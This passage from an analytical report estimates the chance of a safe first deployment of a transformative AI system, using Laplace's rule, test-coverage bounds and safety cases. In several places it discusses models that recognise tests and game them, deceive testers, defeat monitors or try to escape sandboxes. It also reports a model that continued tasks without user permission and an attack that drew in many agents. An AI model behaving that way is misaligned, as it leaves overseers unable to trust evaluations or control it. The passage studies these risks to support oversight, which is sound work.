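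*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) tries two methods that don't depend on adding up the steps of a scenario. In STPA, analysts examine the instructions and controls meant to keep a system safe and work out how each could go wrong. They might find that staff who receive an alert have no authority to stop a run. In FRAM, analysts look for danger that builds up through ordinary variation in how people work, such as reviewers approving an agent's requests a little faster each month. These methods may reveal the interactions that PRA missed on the Shuttle, but they were not designed to produce a probability.

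### Counting clean tests

The test method needs no list of failures. Laplace's division also works for several further trials at once. Under a uniform prior, dividing 1/(n + N + 1) by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that the next N trials are all clean, once n have been:

(n + 1)/(n + N + 1)

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests without a failure and then releases the system for 1,000,000 uses. Both numbers are illustrative, and the second is small for a popular product. With a uniform prior on the failure probability, the chance that no use fails is 1,001/1,001,001, or about 0.1 per cent. Raising that chance to 50 per cent would take 999,999 tests without a failure, in line with Littlewood and Strigini's result that a system that has run without failure has even odds of lasting as long again. With the Jeffreys prior, the chance after 1,000 failure-free tests is about 3 per cent, some thirty times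 higher.

This calculation treats any failure in any use as a failure of the whole deployment. Most faults in AI systems are recoverable, and a fairer version counts only the share c of failures that would be irreversible. The chance of avoiding all of those is approximately

(n + 1)/(n + cN + 1)

After 1,000 clean tests, the chance of success is 91 per cent if one failure in 10,000 is irreversible, but 9 per cent if one in 100 is. Both shares are illustrative. The tests provide no information about the actual share, c, because they produced no failures.

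Both formulas also assume that trials are independent once the failure rate is known, but copies of one model do not give independent trials. The copies share any flaw because they have the same weights, the numbers that training produced. The formulas allow for this, since they assume one failure rate for every trial, but they do not allow for a single event triggering the flaw in many copies at once, as a software update, a breaking news story or a message from another copy could. In the Hugging Face attack, nearly all the agents that had been exchanging messages for hours joined in, so their behaviour is closer to one observation than to hundreds of separate ones.

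If uses of the same kind tend to succeed or fail together, the chance of success depends on the number of different kinds, as with Vesely and Colon's overlapping tests. Suppose the 1,000 tests cover only 10 kinds of situation. If the million uses cover 1,000 kinds, the original formula gives a chance of success of 11/1,011, or about 1 per cent. If they cover only 20 kinds, it gives 11/31, or about 35 per cent. A developer can't count the kinds before release, because users will bring some that nobody has thought of.

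### A ceiling on what tests can show

Let q be the probability that the test evidence applies, meaning that the system behaves in use as it did in testing. Let s be the chance of success if it does. Littlewood and Strigini's cautious method assumes certain failure if it doesn't, so the lower bound on success is

q × s + (1 − q) × 0 = q × s

Since s can't exceed 1, the bound can't exceed q, however many tests the system passes. The table uses an illustrative q of 0.8 and a release of a million independent uses, and treats any failure as fatal. The last column adds a separate argument, explained below, that safeguards would prevent disaster half the time even if the test results were misleading.

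| Clean tests | Chance of success if the tests apply (s) | Lower bound with q = 0.8 | Lower bound with a safeguard argument worth 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.08% | 10.1% |
| 1 million | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 19 million | 95% | 76% | 86% |
| 999 million | 99.9% | 79.9% | 89.9% |
| No limit | 100% | 80% | 90% |

Increasing the number of clean tests from 19 million to 999 million raises the bound by about 4 percentage points, and more testing of the same kind could add at most another tenth of a point. The 80 per cent ceiling limits only what an analyst can claim. The true chance of success may be much higher, since a system that behaves differently in use won't necessarily cause a disaster.

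Passing tests can even lower the ceiling. Suppose that q is 0.8 before testing, and that a system whose tests apply has a 50% chance of passing them all. Otherwise, the system recognises tests and behaves well in them, so it is certain to pass. After a clean record, q falls to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 0.67, because a system that games the tests is more likely to pass them all. Evaluation awareness therefore affects the bound through both the analyst's initial q and how the results change it.

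Bad results don't face the same limit, since a developer can act on a failed test without knowing how well good results would carry over to deployment. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026). According to OpenAI's head of safety systems, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and would continue tasks without asking the user's permission. OpenAI decided not to release it.

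### Arguments that could raise the bound

A developer can raise q by showing that earlier tests predicted behaviour in use. Suppose that in three consecutive releases, users found no serious fault that the tests had missed. Laplace's rule gives the next release a 4/5 chance of the same result, which matches the illustrative q of 0.8. Reaching 0.95 would take 18 such releases, and 0.99 would take 98. This calculation treats a transformative system as exchangeable with the models before it, so the argument about reference classes applies here too.

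*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes giving some staff access to a model that could work on one problem for a long time. The model failed in ways that the pre-deployment tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole runs, and then restored limited access. The new tests make OpenAI less likely to miss similar failures, but a model with a new ability may need tests that nobody has written yet.

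A theory of why a system behaves the way it does could raise q without a long record, as engineers' understanding of wear did for the ion engine. Researchers would have a similar reason to trust a model's tests if they could show from its internal workings that it pursues the same goals in tests and in use.

The other way to raise the bound is to replace the zero in the formula. Let f be the chance of avoiding disaster when the test evidence doesn't apply. The bound becomes

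q × s + (1 − q) × f

Evidence for f has to come from something other than the system's good behaviour, such as limits on its access, monitoring, or proof that people can shut it down. If q is 0.8 and s is 1, an f of 0.9 raises the bound from 80 to 98 per cent. But f applies only when the system behaves differently from how it did in tests, which includes cases where it is deceiving people. A system that can fool its testers is more likely than an ordinary one to defeat its monitors. If that lowers f to 0.2, the bound is only 84 per cent. The best evidence for f therefore comes from exercises in which the system tries to defeat the controls.

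A limited release can raise s by making N smaller. It raises q only if its users and access are close to those of the full release, and it raises f if fewer copies are easier to stop.

### Safety cases and their confidence

Many researchers and developers now propose safety cases instead of a single calculation. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case starts with a main claim, such as that a model can't help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack, and supports it with smaller claims that are each backed by evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal to apply the idea to the most advanced models, takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide what risk is acceptable.

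A reviewer can ask how confident to be in the main claim, which is much like asking for q. Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to answer this for a claim that a model lacks the ability to help with cyber misuse. They found confidence hard to quantify, but trying to do so helped improve the argument. They suggest using language models as the panel in a Delphi process to estimate confidence in the lowest-level claims, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce. But copies of a model probably make many of the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts.

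Even high confidence in each claim can leave the whole argument uncertain. Suppose a case needs ten claims to be true and reviewers are 95 per cent confident in each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten hold is about 60 per cent. If reviewers don't know how the claims depend on one another, the chance could be as low as 50 per cent, because the ten 5 per cent doubts could add up. The deployment may still succeed if a claim is false, so these figures are lower bounds on its chance of success.

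The claim Barrett and colleagues studied, that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability, is also one of the easier kinds to make, because developers can test for that ability. A transformative system would by definition be very capable, so its safety case would probably have to rest on its intentions or on the safeguards around it.

OpenAI took up the idea two months after the attack on Hugging Face, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. The company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of ability brings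 unforeseen complexity.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main recommendations:

- Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, and should set thresholds for blocking a model that recognises too often that it is in a test.
- They should use versions of the model itself to attack the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain it.
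- They should store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter, and monitor agents live, with a system that can pause a run automatically.

In the bound, limits on test recognition support q, while containment and monitoring support f. The guidelines set out practices and evidence but don't include a probability that a run or a release will go well. They cover only this stage of training, not internal or external deployment. Mowshowitz thinks they would be a very large improvement if OpenAI carried them out in full, but isn't sure they would be enough.

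By November, OpenAI had made safety cases part of its own process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. Because the company can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment, it trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to escape or contact agents they should be isolated from. At each stage, reviewers judge whether the combined protections are enough for the model's abilities and access. The decision to proceed or wait follows from that judgement and implies a probability, but OpenAI doesn't publish one.

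Carlsmith gives a probability, but it covers all systems up to 2070. The quantitative risk models can give one for a specific failure, and Barrett and colleagues sought one for a single claim about one kind of misuse. None of these is a lower bound on the success of a first transformative deployment. To provide such a bound, a safety case would have to include q, the chance of success if the tests apply, and the chance that the safeguards hold if the tests don't apply. Outsiders could then dispute each figure separately, and could check q against the developer's record whenever a release revealed a fault that testing had missed.
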